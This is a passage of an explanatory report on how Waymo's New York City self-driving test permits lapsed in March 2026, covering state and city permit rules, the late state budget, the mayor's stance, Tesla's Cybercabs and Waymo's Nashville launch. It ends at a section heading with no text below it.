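# The end of Waymo's New York City testing permits in March 2026, and its launch in Nashville

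## Robotaxis, testing permits and what ended on March 31, 2026

On March 31, 2026, two permits that had let Waymo test self-driving cars in New York City expired, one from the state and one from the city. Eight cars had been driving themselves around parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn, each with a trained person behind the wheel, and had to stop driving themselves from April 1. On April 7, Waymo began carrying public passengers in Nashville, Tennessee, in cars with nobody in the driver's seat.

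Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, operates robotaxis. A robotaxi is an autonomous vehicle (AV) that carries passengers for hire. An AV has an automated system that can do all of the driving, at least in some areas and conditions.

The expiry of the permits ended only Waymo's autonomous testing in New York. In April, the city's Department of Transportation confirmed that both permits had run out and said Waymo had reported no collisions involving the eight cars, according to The City's *Waymo’s Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire* (2026). Waymo's staff may still drive the same cars by hand to collect data. Khalifeh (2026) reported in *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City* that they were still doing so in September, more than five months after the permits lapsed.

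### How the cars drive

A Waymo car senses the road with cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures the distance to objects around it). Its software locates the car by comparing the sensor readings with a detailed map that Waymo made beforehand. The map already shows fixed features such as lanes, curbs and traffic signals, so the software mainly has to deal with things that move. It predicts where nearby people and vehicles will go, picks a path and a speed, and repeats the process many times a second. The need for a map is one reason Waymo can't run its cars in a new city as soon as they arrive.

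Waymo's cars are driverless in the sense that nobody in the car is driving, but a remote team helps when the software meets a situation it can't resolve. The remote worker normally gives advice, such as which way to go around an obstruction, while the software keeps control of the steering and brakes. California's regulator collects figures on this. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 161,824 stops for remote assistance there in the third quarter of 2026. That is 4.9 for every 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter, and about four for every 100 rides.

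Whether a car that needs help this often counts as self-driving usually depends on who must keep it safe at any given moment. Engineers classify this on a scale from 0 to 5 published by the standards body SAE International, and two of its levels matter in New York. At Level 2, the system steers and controls the speed, but a human must watch the road at all times and be ready to take over. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within set limits and needs no human to take over. If it gets stuck, it must bring the car to a safe stop by itself, whether or not anyone answers the call for help.

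The "set limits" can be a service area, a type of road or a kind of weather. For example, the Transport Workers Union, which opposes robotaxis, says that Waymo admitted at a public hearing in Boston that its cars weren't ready to drive themselves in snow, according to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Stopped Testing Robotaxis In New York City, So What Now?* A car with that restriction is still Level 4.

A system's level depends on what its maker designed it to do, not on whether someone is in the driver's seat. Waymo's eight test cars always had a safety driver (a trained person behind the wheel, ready to take control), but they needed permits because they were Level 4. In the late summer of 2026, Tesla's Cybercabs appeared on the same streets, also with a person behind the wheel. Khalifeh (2026), in *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*, reported DOT's view that Tesla was running a supervised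 Level 2 system and so needed no permit. DOT officials had first learned of the cars by spotting them on the road. Jalopnik pointed out that since April, a Waymo car in New York has had less freedom to drive itself than an ordinary Tesla.

### The size of the service

The City counted ten US cities where Waymo was offering driverless service (rides with nobody in the driver's seat) in April 2026. Hong (2026) reported in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* that the number was 15 at the end of October, and that Waymo listed 15 more cities as "up next". These counts include cities where riders still need an invitation. Waymo had 4,000 cars in October, and DiMauro (2026) reported in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that the company wanted 20,000 by the end of 2027.

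Weekly ride totals are less certain. Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in February 2026. By June the total was above 500,000, with a target of one million by the end of the year, according to The Next Web's *New York City has defeated Waymo*. The best figure since then covers only California, where Hubbard put the total at about 357,000 rides a week in September, a record for the state.

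Estimating a national total from the California figure requires guessing California's share of the fleet. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) repeats Bloomberg's estimates of the number of cars in each city at the start of September. They add up to a little over 3,600 cars, about 2,100 of them in San Francisco and Los Angeles. If cars elsewhere were as busy as California's, Waymo was giving very roughly 600,000 rides a week nationally. That is probably too high, because Waymo had only just begun to take riders in several of the other cities. The fleet estimates are also secondhand. Still, the calculation suggests that Waymo was well short of a million rides a week in September.

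Waymo is paying for much of this growth with outside money. Investors put in $16 billion in February, in a round that valued the company at $126 billion, and lenders added $5 billion in October. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and some other businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, Hong reported.

According to the same Bloomberg estimates, Waymo had more than 100 cars in Nashville by September. Its eight New York cars would have been one in 500 of its October fleet, and they never carried a paying passenger. In New York, Waymo mainly lost its position in a very large market it had hoped to enter.

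### From mapping to open service

Waymo usually brings a city into service in five stages:

1. People drive the cars by hand and map the streets.
2. The cars drive themselves with a safety driver behind the wheel.
3. The driver's seat is empty, and only Waymo employees ride.
4. Waymo invites members of the public from a waiting list, some at a time.
5. Anyone can download the app and hail a car.

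This sequence is Waymo's own, and no law requires it. The steps can overlap. Jalopnik describes a usual routine in which a few cars with human operators do the mapping and the early testing together. The later steps are easier to date because Waymo announces them. On July 8, 2026, it said that cars in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa would soon run without a specialist behind the wheel, at first for employees only. Waymo took its first public riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September. By October 14, the service was open to everyone in San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

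Nashville reached the fourth stage on April 7, when Waymo began carrying ordinary people in cars with no driver, within an area of about 60 square miles. Waymo invited riders "on a rolling basis" and handed out access codes that let some of them skip the line, so the service was not yet open to everyone, although the launch is often described as an opening to the public. Nashville reached the fifth stage eleven weeks later, on June 25, after Waymo had carried tens of thousands of people from its list. Dallas and Houston, which had both begun with invited riders in February, took about six months to make the same move.

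New York was at the second stage until March 31, when Waymo's testing permits expired. It then went back to the first stage, because Waymo can now only drive its cars there manually. In April 2026, New York was three stages behind Nashville.

State law kept New York from moving to the third stage during the tests, however well they went. NYC DOT's *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City* explains that the law required a test vehicle operator (the state's term for a safety driver) to be present and ready to take control whenever the system was on. The gap between the cities therefore doesn't show how well the cars coped with each one. Waymo has published little about how close the cars were to being ready for New York's streets, and it declined to share findings from its months of testing there when The City asked for them.

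Even after a city reaches the fifth stage, Waymo goes back to earlier stages whenever it adds something, such as freeways or a new car model. When it opened Dallas to everyone in August, it had not yet begun driverless tests on the city's freeways, which it called the last step before taking riders there. In July it was running a new model, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board, although its other models had by then driven more than 200 million miles without one.

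### Who has a say in New York

Waymo needs something from each of four authorities before it can sell driverless rides in New York City.

- The state legislature and the governor make the law that requires a human driver, and in February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow commercial robotaxis elsewhere in the state after talks with legislators and others, as Bloomberg's *New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026) reported.
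- The state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the state permit, which covers testing and demonstrating AV technology.
- The city's DOT issues the city permit, for which a company can apply only once it has the state one.
- The Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) licenses the city's taxis, its for-hire vehicles (cars that carry paying passengers by prior booking, including Uber's and Lyft's) and their drivers, and it told Khalifeh that its rules don't currently allow AVs in for-hire service.

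The permits that expired on March 31 came only from the DMV and DOT. Renewing both would have returned Waymo to the second stage, with a safety driver in every car and no fares.

### Expired, refused, suspended or revoked

A permit can stop being usable in several ways, which accounts of the New York case often confuse. A permit expires when it reaches its end date without being extended, which requires no decision from anyone. A refusal occurs when a company applies for a new permit or a renewal and the agency turns it down. An agency can also suspend or revoke a permit that is still in effect. Suspension halts its use for a time, usually until the holder has fixed or explained something, while revocation cancels it outright.

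In October 2023, California's DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, on safety grounds after a Cruise car struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. There is no record of New York making a similar decision about a particular company.

Waymo's New York City testing permits expired. NYC DOT listed the city permit as "active through March 31, 2026", and its spokesperson described both permits in the same terms. The Transport Workers Union's *Transportation Technology Newsletter* later said that DOT had "declined to renew" the permits, citing The City. But The City's article describes the permits as expired and mentions no application that DOT rejected. DOT also had no authority to renew one of the two permits. The Next Web attributed a decision not to renew the permits to Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026.

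"Declined to renew" doesn't quite fit, because the state permit lapsed on the same day. Waymo was hoping that the state budget, then under negotiation in Albany, would revive it. Until that happened, the company couldn't meet the first condition for a city permit, so even a supportive mayor could not have restarted the tests alone. These versions still have some merit, since an official who dislikes a program can let its permit run out without refusing anything, and Mamdani had spoken publicly of siding with taxi drivers if Waymo came to the city. Zipper (2026), in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*, wrote that the pilot "was allowed to expire", which seems about right because it allows for reluctance at City Hall without implying a formal decision.

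When an agency refuses or revokes a permit, it normally has to give a reason, which the company can contest and officials in other cities can study. Waymo's New York permits lapsed without any finding about its cars, good or bad, so opponents of robotaxis can't fairly cite March 31 as a judgment that the cars were unsafe. The lapse doesn't bar Waymo from returning, but the company would have to start with the state permit.

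## Getting permission to test in New York City, and how Waymo used it

### The state permit

Section 1226 of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law requires drivers to keep at least one hand on the steering wheel whenever the car is moving (New York State Senate, *Control of steering mechanism*, 2014). It allows for drivers who steer with a prosthetic device, but has no exception for cars that steer themselves. A safety driver who took both hands off the wheel to let the software drive would break the law.

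The New York State Legislature (2017) made an exception to section 1226 in that year's budget. Part FF of chapter 55 of the laws of 2017 lets the head of the DMV approve AV demonstrations and tests on public roads. The exception applies only while a car is using its AV technology, and the other rules of the road still apply. The tests are meant to assess how far the technology has developed and to begin identifying its effects on safety, traffic control, traffic enforcement and emergency services. The law has no provision for selling rides.

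As passed in 2017, the law set four main conditions for a test:

- A person with a valid license for that type of vehicle must be in the car the whole time it is on a public road.
- The car must meet federal safety standards and New York's inspection standards.
- The car must have at least $5 million in financial security, which in practice means insurance.
- The state police must directly supervise the test.

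In 2018, legislators also required companies to give police and first responders a law enforcement interaction plan, which explains how to deal with the cars in emergencies and traffic stops, Newsday reported.

The 2017 text requires the licensed person to be in the vehicle, but not necessarily in the driver's seat. When the state opened applications, it required that person to be in the driver's seat at all times, according to Mass Transit's *Governor Cuomo Announces Autonomous Vehicle Testing to Begin in New York State*. The difference could matter if New York wants to loosen the tests gradually. Under the 2017 wording, the DMV might be able to let a company move its safety driver to the passenger seat, as some AV companies do late in testing. Taking the person out of the car would need a new law.

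The state requires little reporting. The law required the DMV to report to the governor and legislative leaders on where the tests took place and what effects they had. The DMV in turn asks each company for a report. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, company reports for the first round of tests were to cover dates, locations, total miles and any findings about safety, traffic and emergency services. The compliance publisher J. J. Keller gives March 1, 2025, as the deadline for reports on the round that ended on April 1, 2026. If that date is right, the deadline had passed before Waymo applied to test in New York City.

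Few companies used the law at first. Audi was the earliest, with a demonstration in Albany. A driver steered an Audi A7 by hand from the city center to Interstate 90, then switched on the automated system. The state's terms did not distinguish between that highway and New York City's streets, where testing is much harder.

### The city permit

Until 2021, a company with a state permit could test in New York City without asking the city. DOT then adopted a rule requiring a second permit. In NYC DOT's *Notice of Adoption*, then-commissioner Henry Gutman wrote that the rule had to take effect at once because a company had already begun testing on the city's streets, DOT had no part in the DMV's review, and the state didn't tell DOT when a company was about to start. Even so, the city took more than two years to open applications. The New York City Mayor's Office (2024) announced the permit program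 on March 28, 2024.

An applicant must show that the DMV has approved each car, and must pay $5,000 a year. The penalty for testing without a permit is $5,000 a day.

DOT bases its review mostly on documents that the company supplies. The application form, NYC DOT's *Autonomous Vehicle Demonstration or Testing Permit Program*, begins with questions about the company's record in other places, especially dense cities. The company must list every crash involving its cars in the past three years, including minor ones. It must also report how often its cars sped, ignored signals, failed to yield or blocked traffic in the past 12 months. DOT also asks for the number of miles driven with a safety driver, without one, and with members of the public on board.

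In the rest of the application, the company describes the streets, hours and weather in which it wants to test, how it trains its safety drivers, and what they will do if the software fails. It must carry at least $5 million in automobile insurance, with at least $3 million for personal liability and $2 million for property damage.

The most demanding item appears to be a certification that the test cars will operate in New York City "more safely than a human driver". DOT applies this standard to the car and its safety driver together, so a mediocre system could meet it if the safety driver were attentive enough. The company makes the certification itself and supports it with evidence from earlier driving. A city permit therefore doesn't mean DOT has found that the software drives better than people do.

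The company must take DOT officials on a test drive at least 10 business days before testing begins, and must complete a demonstration in each area where it wants to test. It must also send DOT lists of its cars and trained safety drivers at least 20 business days in advance.

The rule gives DOT five grounds for refusing a permit:

- an unsafe record in New York or another city
- missing certifications
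- inadequate proof of insurance
- a breach of an earlier permit's conditions
- a failure to follow the company's own safety plan or police plan

A company that DOT turns down has 15 days to appeal to the commissioner, and DOT must decide the appeal within 30 days. The five grounds for refusing a permit all concern safety or compliance, not jobs or congestion. After the permits expired in 2026, a DOT spokesperson told The City that any AV policy decisions would "center workers and their well-being". If that list of five is complete, DOT would struggle to refuse a qualified applicant to protect workers without changing its rule.

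Once it has a permit, a company can test only on the dates, at the hours and in the areas that DOT has approved, and it needs DOT's agreement to add cars. It must tell DOT within four hours about any crash that causes death, injury or property damage. (DOT had proposed two hours, and doubled it after public comments.) The company also sends DOT regular data, including:

- miles driven in total, and miles driven by the software
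- where and when each car operated
- the length of safety drivers' shifts
- crashes and safety-related traffic violations
- each occasion on which a safety driver took over from the software

DOT can suspend or revoke the permit if the company breaks the terms. Normally it must offer a hearing first, but if the breach concerns safety, DOT can act immediately and hold the hearing within two business days. Either way, the company has 24 hours to stop testing.

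If a company wants to carry passengers for hire in its test cars, both it and its safety drivers must also comply with the TLC's rules, which includes getting TLC licenses, according to NYC DOT. No company can currently do this, because the TLC's rules don't allow AVs in for-hire service. Waymo tested without passengers, so it never reached that stage.

### Waymo's permit and its extensions

Waymo was the first company to apply for the city permit, according to Kassem and Khan's (2025) *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Hit NYC Streets, Sparking Concerns for Taxi Drivers*. It applied in June 2025, more than a year after applications opened. Its cars had already mapped parts of the city in 2021, according to Engadget's *Waymo can now test its self-driving vehicles in New York City*.

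Mayor Eric Adams announced the permit on August 22, 2025. It allowed up to eight cars, and Waymo used electric Jaguar I-PACEs, which it already ran elsewhere. The cars could drive themselves in Manhattan south of 112th Street and in a small part of Brooklyn bounded by Atlantic Avenue to the south and Carlton Avenue to the east. This area excluded both of the city's major airports. Gothamist's *New York City gives self-driving taxi firm Waymo the green light* (2025) reported the same day that Waymo could not pick up passengers.

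DOT's rule provides for year-long permits, but Waymo's first one was much shorter. It ran until late September, and Waymo could apply for more time, according to CBS News' *Self-driving cars coming to NYC as Waymo is given green light*. DOT later extended the permit to the end of December, and then to March 31, 2026. Waymo disclosed the last extension to the magazine City & State in December, in *Could self-driving cars be on a collision course with Zohran Mamdani?*.

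The extensions brought the permit's total length to a little over seven months, though Gothamist later called it a six-month permit. The fleet was still eight cars in December. Because DOT issued the permit in short pieces, it could end the tests every few months by not extending it, without showing that Waymo had broken a rule. The outgoing Adams administration granted the last extension, which carried the tests three months into Zohran Mamdani's term and ended the day before the state testing law's sunset date.

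### When the cars began to drive themselves

Accounts differ on whether the tests began in July or August 2025, probably because some include manual driving. The state law covers a car only while it is using its AV technology, so Waymo's staff can drive the same Jaguar by hand, with its sensors recording, without either permit. They did this before the permits existed and were doing it again after the permits expired, so a Waymo car seen in July could have been driven manually.

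Waymo could not lawfully begin self-driving in the city until DOT issued its permit on August 22. That date is consistent with City & State's description of testing "since this summer" and The City's report that Adams gave the go-ahead in August.

August 22 is best treated as the date Waymo became allowed to test, because its cars may not have driven themselves until after August. On its form, DOT tells companies to complete the lists of drivers and cars after they receive the permit and at least 20 business days before they start testing. Twenty business days after August 22 was September 22, about a week before the first permit was due to end. DOT may have accepted Waymo's lists early or shortened the wait, and a one-month delay would still have left about six months for testing.

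### What the tests produced

Waymo told Khalifeh that its cars had driven thousands of autonomous miles under the permit. It said it had submitted 10 reports to DOT and met with the department more than 20 times. If so, DOT received a report roughly every three weeks and met with Waymo about every 11 days, which is close supervision for eight cars.

Waymo's test driving in New York was modest, though the company gave the mileage only as "thousands." If the total was 10,000 miles, each car averaged less than six miles a day over the life of the permit. Unless the true figure was several times higher, the cars must have spent most of their time parked or under manual control. By comparison, Waymo told The City in April 2026 that its cars had driven 170 million miles in other cities with no human driver.

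DOT's statement that Waymo reported no collisions is based on the company's own notices. Waymo had good reason to report honestly, because it could have lost the permit for hiding a crash, which would have broken the permit's terms. A collision in Manhattan would probably have attracted attention anyway.

 

A safety driver was also there to prevent collisions, and the cars drove too few miles for anyone to learn much about the software from a clean record.

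The number of times safety drivers took over would be more informative, especially with the reasons and locations. The permit required Waymo to report that information to DOT, along with any safety-related traffic violations. Waymo has not made its findings public, and told The City only that the tests had "strong foundational similarities" with its operations in San Francisco and elsewhere. Sam Schwartz, a former New York City traffic commissioner who now directs transportation research at Hunter College's Roosevelt House, told The City that all the AV companies "have been opaque with their data".

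A public records request may be another way to get the figures. DOT warns applicants on its form that New York's Freedom of Information Law applies to the records it holds. Companies can ask DOT to withhold trade secrets or material that would hurt their competitive position, and Waymo might well do so for its takeover data. But DOT would have to decide whether the data qualified, and basic facts such as mileage seem harder to protect. The 10 reports would be the obvious documents to request for an official in another city who wants to learn from New York's tests.

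### Tesla's Cybercabs and the limits of the procedure

In late August 2026, an editor at Gothamist saw a Tesla Cybercab at the entrance to the Brooklyn-Battery Tunnel. A reporter saw another in Lower Manhattan in early September. Both had Texas license plates, Khalifeh reported. Tesla had just launched the Cybercab in Texas and Florida as a fully autonomous taxi with no steering wheel, but the cars in New York had one, with a person sitting behind it. The state DMV said Tesla had not applied for a testing permit.

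According to DOT, Tesla didn't need a permit. Its spokesperson, Vincent Barone, said Tesla was testing a Level 2 driver assistance system, which needs the driver's constant attention. In DOT's view, only a Level 4 system such as Waymo's is autonomous, so only Waymo was testing AV technology.

This explanation fits poorly with the wording of the rules. Both the 2017 state law and the city rule define AV technology as hardware and software that can perform "part or all of the dynamic driving task on a sustained basis". The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of driving, such as steering, braking and responding to traffic. A Level 2 system like Tesla's does part of that work, because it steers and controls the speed for long stretches, so the definition, read literally, includes it.

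A better defense of DOT's conclusion is that the state law doesn't directly ban testing without a permit. It lets the DMV exempt a test from section 1226, which requires drivers to keep a hand on the wheel. A Cybercab driver who keeps one hand on the wheel already obeys section 1226 and doesn't need the exemption.

But by the same argument, Waymo's safety drivers could have put a hand on the wheel on April 1 and kept testing without a state permit, yet neither DOT nor Waymo has treated the law that way. The argument would also make each Cybercab trip legal or illegal depending on where the driver's hands were. DOT's explanation was about whether the driver was paying attention, which section 1226 doesn't mention.

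The city rule also has a gap. It requires a company to get a city permit if it "has already received approval" from the DMV and wants to test in the city. Tesla had no DMV approval. Read literally, the rule exempts any company that skips the state permit, which can't be what DOT intended. The penalty for testing without a city permit isn't limited to companies with DMV approval, so DOT could argue that the rule covers everyone. Barone told Khalifeh that any company wanting to test AV technology would need both approvals.

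DOT has practical reasons to read the definition narrowly. Many ordinary cars have Level 2 features, and a literal reading could require a permit whenever a carmaker tested a new version on a New York street. Basing the requirement on what the system can do without supervision limits the procedure to the kind of cars that prompted it.

But DOT can apply that distinction only if it knows what a system is designed to do. If the New York Cybercabs were running the software that drives Tesla's taxis in Texas, with a person on board as a precaution, they were Level 4 cars under test, just as Waymo's were. If they were running the supervised system that Tesla sells to ordinary owners, DOT classed them correctly. A passerby couldn't tell the difference, and Tesla didn't answer Khalifeh's questions. The company was advertising in Queens and Buffalo for "AI safety operators" and "data collection supervisors"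 for self-driving cars, which suggests that it was preparing for more than driver assistance but doesn't show which software the cars were using in September.

Matthew Wansley, a professor at Cardozo School of Law who specializes in AVs, supports DOT's label but criticizes Tesla. He told Khalifeh that the company was creating an illusion of having an automated driving system when "the technology is not there yet". The transportation analyst Bruce Schaller suggested that Tesla might be trying to build public support before regulators could act, as Uber had done in New York, though he called this speculation. Waymo, which had gone through the whole procedure and has an interest in seeing its rival held to the same terms, said that the arrival of more operators showed the need for "a rigorous framework".

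The classification greatly affects what DOT can find out. Under the city permit, Waymo had to name its safety drivers, stay within a mapped area, report crashes within four hours and count the times a person took over. Tesla didn't have to do any of this for DOT. When Khalifeh first reported on the Cybercabs, it wasn't clear how many were on the city's streets.

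## Renewing the permits, and why they lapsed

To keep testing after March 31, Waymo needed a new state permit from the DMV and then a new city permit from DOT. The law that lets the DMV issue state permits expired on April 1 because the budget that would have extended it was late. The city permit depended on the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who hadn't said what he would do.

### The state law's sunset date

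The 2017 law that allows AV tests is temporary. It was originally set to expire on April 1, 2018, one year after it took effect, unless the legislature extended it (Insurance Journal, 2017). Companies had to report on their tests by March 1, 2018, which would have given the state a month to review the results before the law expired.

The legislature has extended the law repeatedly since then. In 2024 it moved the expiration date to April 1, 2026, and in the same act it set that date for laws on DMV fees and an online accident prevention course. New York's fiscal year also begins on April 1. Governor Hochul put the next extension in her 2026 budget, so the testing law could expire if the budget was late, even if the delay had nothing to do with self-driving cars.

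The extension began as a small part of a larger proposal. The governor's January memo, which the New York State Assembly published, lists it next to her plan to allow for-hire AVs outside New York City. Her office confirmed on February 19 that she had dropped the for-hire plan, according to Transport Topics' *New York Pulls Robotaxi Plan in Blow to Waymo Expansion*. The extension stayed in the bill, so the legislators who resisted paid robotaxis don't seem to have resisted testing.

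### How the late budget affected testing

By March 30, budget talks had stalled over car insurance, the state's climate law and taxes on high earners, according to *Governor Hochul Sends Emergency Appropriation Bill to Legislature to Continue Spending* (2026), a bulletin from the state's association of family doctors (NYSAFP). It didn't list autonomous vehicles among the disputes. That evening, Hochul sent the legislature two stopgap bills, one to fund state government through April 7 and the other to keep certain DMV fees in force.

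The DMV bill would have been a natural place to extend the testing law too. It replaces 2026 with 2028 in two older laws on the DMV's fees and costs, until the full budget takes over (New York State Senate, *Assembly Bill A10761*, 2026). Extending the testing law would have required one more change of the same kind. No official seems to have explained the omission. Money is a plausible reason, because the state would have lost revenue if the fees had lapsed but lost none when the testing law did.

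Legislators then kept the government running with a series of short-term spending bills, known as budget extenders. They passed the 12th on May 14, while leaders were still discussing how to help cities such as Buffalo with their deficits, according to WAMC's *State lawmakers pass a 12th budget extender* (2026). Hochul signed another on May 20 that covered spending through May 26, according to the bill-tracking site BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 10544* (2026).

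These extenders don't appear to have covered the gap in the testing law. The second, which the New York State Legislature (2026) took up in early April, funds state salaries, the courts and Medicaid, among other things. It lets agencies operate "in accordance with existing law" but doesn't mention AVs or change any sunset date for them. The official summary of the May 20 extender also covers only spending.

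Waymo's statements are consistent with this. In April, after the first extenders had passed, it told The City that it hoped the budget would renew the state permit. It would have had little reason to wait for the budget if an extender had already renewed the permit.

### What the legislature passed in May

The final version of the transportation budget bill appeared on May 25, and both houses passed it the next day, according to BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 10008* (2026). Legislators normally have to wait three days before voting on a new text, but Hochul waived the wait with a "message of necessity". The legislature finished the rest of the budget late on May 27 (Bloomberg Government, *NY Lawmakers Approve Final Budget After Delay*, 2026). When Hochul signed off on the budget on May 28 (Rivers, *NY passes $268 billion state budget that Hochul says will lower costs*, 2026), the testing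 law had been expired for eight weeks.

Part E of the enacted transportation bill (New York State Legislature, 2026) has two short sections. The first changes only the date on which the 2017 law's provision allowing tests "shall expire and be deemed repealed", from April 1, 2026 to April 1, 2028. The second reads, in full, "This act shall take effect immediately."

Part E contains nothing about the weeks between April 1 and late May. Part A of the same bill, which extends the DMV fees, also takes effect immediately, but is treated as having been "in full force and effect on and after April 1, 2026". Part B, on the online course, has the same provision. Under the bill's opening section, each part's own last section sets its effective date, so the wording in Parts A and B doesn't apply to Part E.

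| Law with a sunset date of April 1, 2026 | Included in the DMV stopgap of March 30? | Backdated to April 1 by the May budget? | New sunset date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMV fees and costs (Part A) | Yes | Yes | April 1, 2028 |
| Online accident prevention course (Part B) | No | Yes | April 1, 2028 |
| AV testing (Part E) | No | No | April 1, 2028 |

The difference may be only a matter of drafting. No court or agency appears to have said how it affects tests done in April or May. It matters little in practice for Waymo, whose cars had stopped driving themselves. It could matter if another company had kept testing elsewhere in the state under an older permit and had a crash during those weeks.

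Part E shows 2026 as the year it replaces, but this doesn't prove that no stopgap had extended the testing law in the meantime. Part A also shows 2026, even though the March stopgap had already changed that date to 2028. The extenders and Waymo's April statement are more useful evidence.

Extending the law also didn't renew Waymo's permit. The legislature decides whether the DMV may approve tests at all, and the DMV then decides whether to approve a particular company's tests. Waymo's comment to The City, that the budget might renew the permit, combines these two steps. Part E dealt with the first step and didn't extend any permit the DMV had already issued, so Waymo still needed the DMV to act before it could resume testing in the city.

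DOT seems to consider the state procedure open again. When its spokesperson, Barone, described the two required approvals to Khalifeh in September, he did not suggest that the state approval was unavailable.

The new sunset date again falls on the first day of a fiscal year. If legislators leave the next extension to the 2028 budget and that budget is late, tests could stop for the same reason. Legislators could avoid this by passing a separate bill before then, or by adding the testing law to whatever stopgap they use for the DMV's fees.

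### The mayor's position

City & State reported in December 2025 that any extension beyond March 31 would need approval from Mamdani's administration and whoever he chose to lead DOT. Few people expected him to rush to open the city to self-driving cars.

Mamdani's ties to taxi drivers were a large part of the reason. In 2021, as a member of the State Assembly, he joined drivers on a hunger strike. Many had borrowed heavily to buy medallions, the licenses yellow cabs need, and after prices collapsed they owed far more than the medallions were worth. The Next Web mentioned the strike in describing his position on Waymo. But the strike was about debt, so it shows that he tends to side with drivers, not how he would handle an application to test eight cars.

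Gizmodo's *Waymo Has Stopped Testing Its Robotaxis in New York City* recounts a press conference around the time the permits lapsed, at which a reporter asked Mamdani whether the city would renew Waymo's permit if the DMV approved its testing license. Mamdani avoided the question, replying that a company like Waymo would find a city government "committed to delivering for the workers who keep the city running". He included taxi drivers among those workers, and said they had been promised a way into the middle class "only to have the rug pulled out from under them".

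This answer left him free to refuse a permit, grant one, or ask for something in return, such as protection for drivers. According to Jalopnik, DOT gave no indication of whether it would renew the permits. Barone told The City in April that the department's "top priority for AV testing is public safety" and that decisions on AVs would center on workers, "as the mayor has made clear". Zipper wrote in late April that Mamdani did not seem eager to revive the tests.

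The two priorities in DOT's statement, safety and jobs, don't obviously lead to the same conclusion. The department had a clean but very short safety record from Waymo's cars. The tests didn't threaten jobs, since each car had a paid safety driver and carried no passengers. The objection on behalf of workers is to the commercial service that might follow.

A mayor who opposed that service could still allow more tests, because Waymo can't sell rides in the city without further changes to state law and the TLC's rules. The argument for stopping the tests anyway is that they help Waymo build support for those changes. Waymo could show legislators each month without a crash, and future passengers would get used to seeing the cars. In the months before the permits expired, the transport workers' union, TWU, had called on city officials to end the tests.

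### Whether the city refused

There is no public record of Waymo applying for a city permit beyond March 31, or of DOT rejecting such an application. Saying that Mamdani "declined to renew" the permit implies that he had a request, or at least a decision to make.

The accounts that describe a refusal give little evidence of one. In TWU's newsletter, union president John Samuelsen praised Mamdani for "denying Waymo's ability to operate autonomously in NYC". The union had campaigned for that result, so it had a reason to present the lapse as the mayor's decision. The Next Web made its claim in June, and may have meant only that Mamdani had done nothing to bring the permit back.

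A formal refusal would probably have left more evidence. Companies can appeal when DOT turns them down, but neither DOT nor Waymo has mentioned a refusal or an appeal. When the tests ended, Waymo told The City that it was "disappointed with the governor's decision" to withdraw her robotaxi proposal, but did not criticize the mayor. Waymo may have been protecting its relationship with the city, since it will need DOT's approval if it returns. But in September, it was still telling reporters that it had partnered closely with the department.

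The timing can also explain the lapse without a refusal. The Adams administration had already set the March 31 end date, and by late March the budget was clearly going to be late. Since NYC DOT's rule requires state approval first, Waymo had little reason to ask the city for an extension, and DOT had little reason to decide on one.

Until the state extended its law in late May, nobody could find out whether Mamdani would have allowed the tests to continue, though he may well have been glad to see them end.

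### The permits since May

The late budget can explain only the first eight weeks of the interruption, less than a quarter of the time between April 1 and early December 2026. Since those eight weeks ended, the DMV has again had legal authority to approve tests, but Waymo still has no known permit from the state or the city.

In late July, two months after the budget, NYC DOT's public list still showed only Waymo's permit, with the same end date. In September, Waymo told Khalifeh that it was proud to be the "first and only company" to earn the city's permit, and referred to "that testing period" as over. There has been no sign of a new permit from either agency since.

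Enough time has passed for an application to have produced a result. Waymo's first city application took about two months, from June to August 2025. If the company had reapplied to the DMV as soon as the budget passed, and then to DOT, it could reasonably have expected a decision by the fall, unless one of the agencies was much slower than before.

One explanation is that Waymo hasn't applied. In April it promised only to "evaluate" its New York City operations if the state permit came back. More testing would have limited value to the company because state law would still require a safety driver in every car. Applying would also carry some risk, because opponents in other cities could cite a refusal by DOT, while an expired permit is of little use to them.

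The other possibility is that Waymo has applied and one of the agencies is holding the application. But the company didn't mention a pending request in September, when it had a good opportunity to do so while commenting on the arrival of Tesla's Cybercabs. This makes it more likely that Waymo hasn't applied, although companies often keep quiet about applications while an agency is considering them. A public records request to the DMV and DOT for any AV testing application since January 2026 could show whether Waymo has applied.

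Waymo has continued to try to change state law. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that the group began a campaign in mid-September to bring self-driving cars to New York state. Its supporters include Christine Quinn, a former speaker of the City Council, and Mark Schroeder, a former commissioner of the DMV, the agency that would issue a new state permit. The campaign would make sense if Waymo wants permission to remove the driver more than it wants another few months of supervised tests.

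Meanwhile, Waymo's staff have kept driving its cars by hand, which needs no permit. A report that Waymo was "testing" in New York in September could describe these drives, and doesn't mean either permit was in force.

Manual driving lets Waymo update its maps and record how people, bikes and delivery trucks move around the city. Engineers can use the recordings to check what the software would have done in the same situations. But the recordings can't show how other people on the street would have reacted to the software's choices, or how often a safety driver would have had to take over. DOT also learns less now, because the permit had required Waymo to send it regular reports.

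## Changing state law to allow paid rides without a driver

New permits from the DMV and DOT would have let Waymo resume its tests in New York City, but not sell driverless rides. The state legislature first has to allow commercial service and end the requirement for a licensed person in the car, because neither the DMV nor the city can waive these limits.

In January 2026, Governor Hochul proposed changing state law to allow paid rides without a driver outside New York City. She withdrew the plan a month later. Legislators have since had several other bills to consider, including one that would ban driverless taxis outright.

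### The governor's proposal

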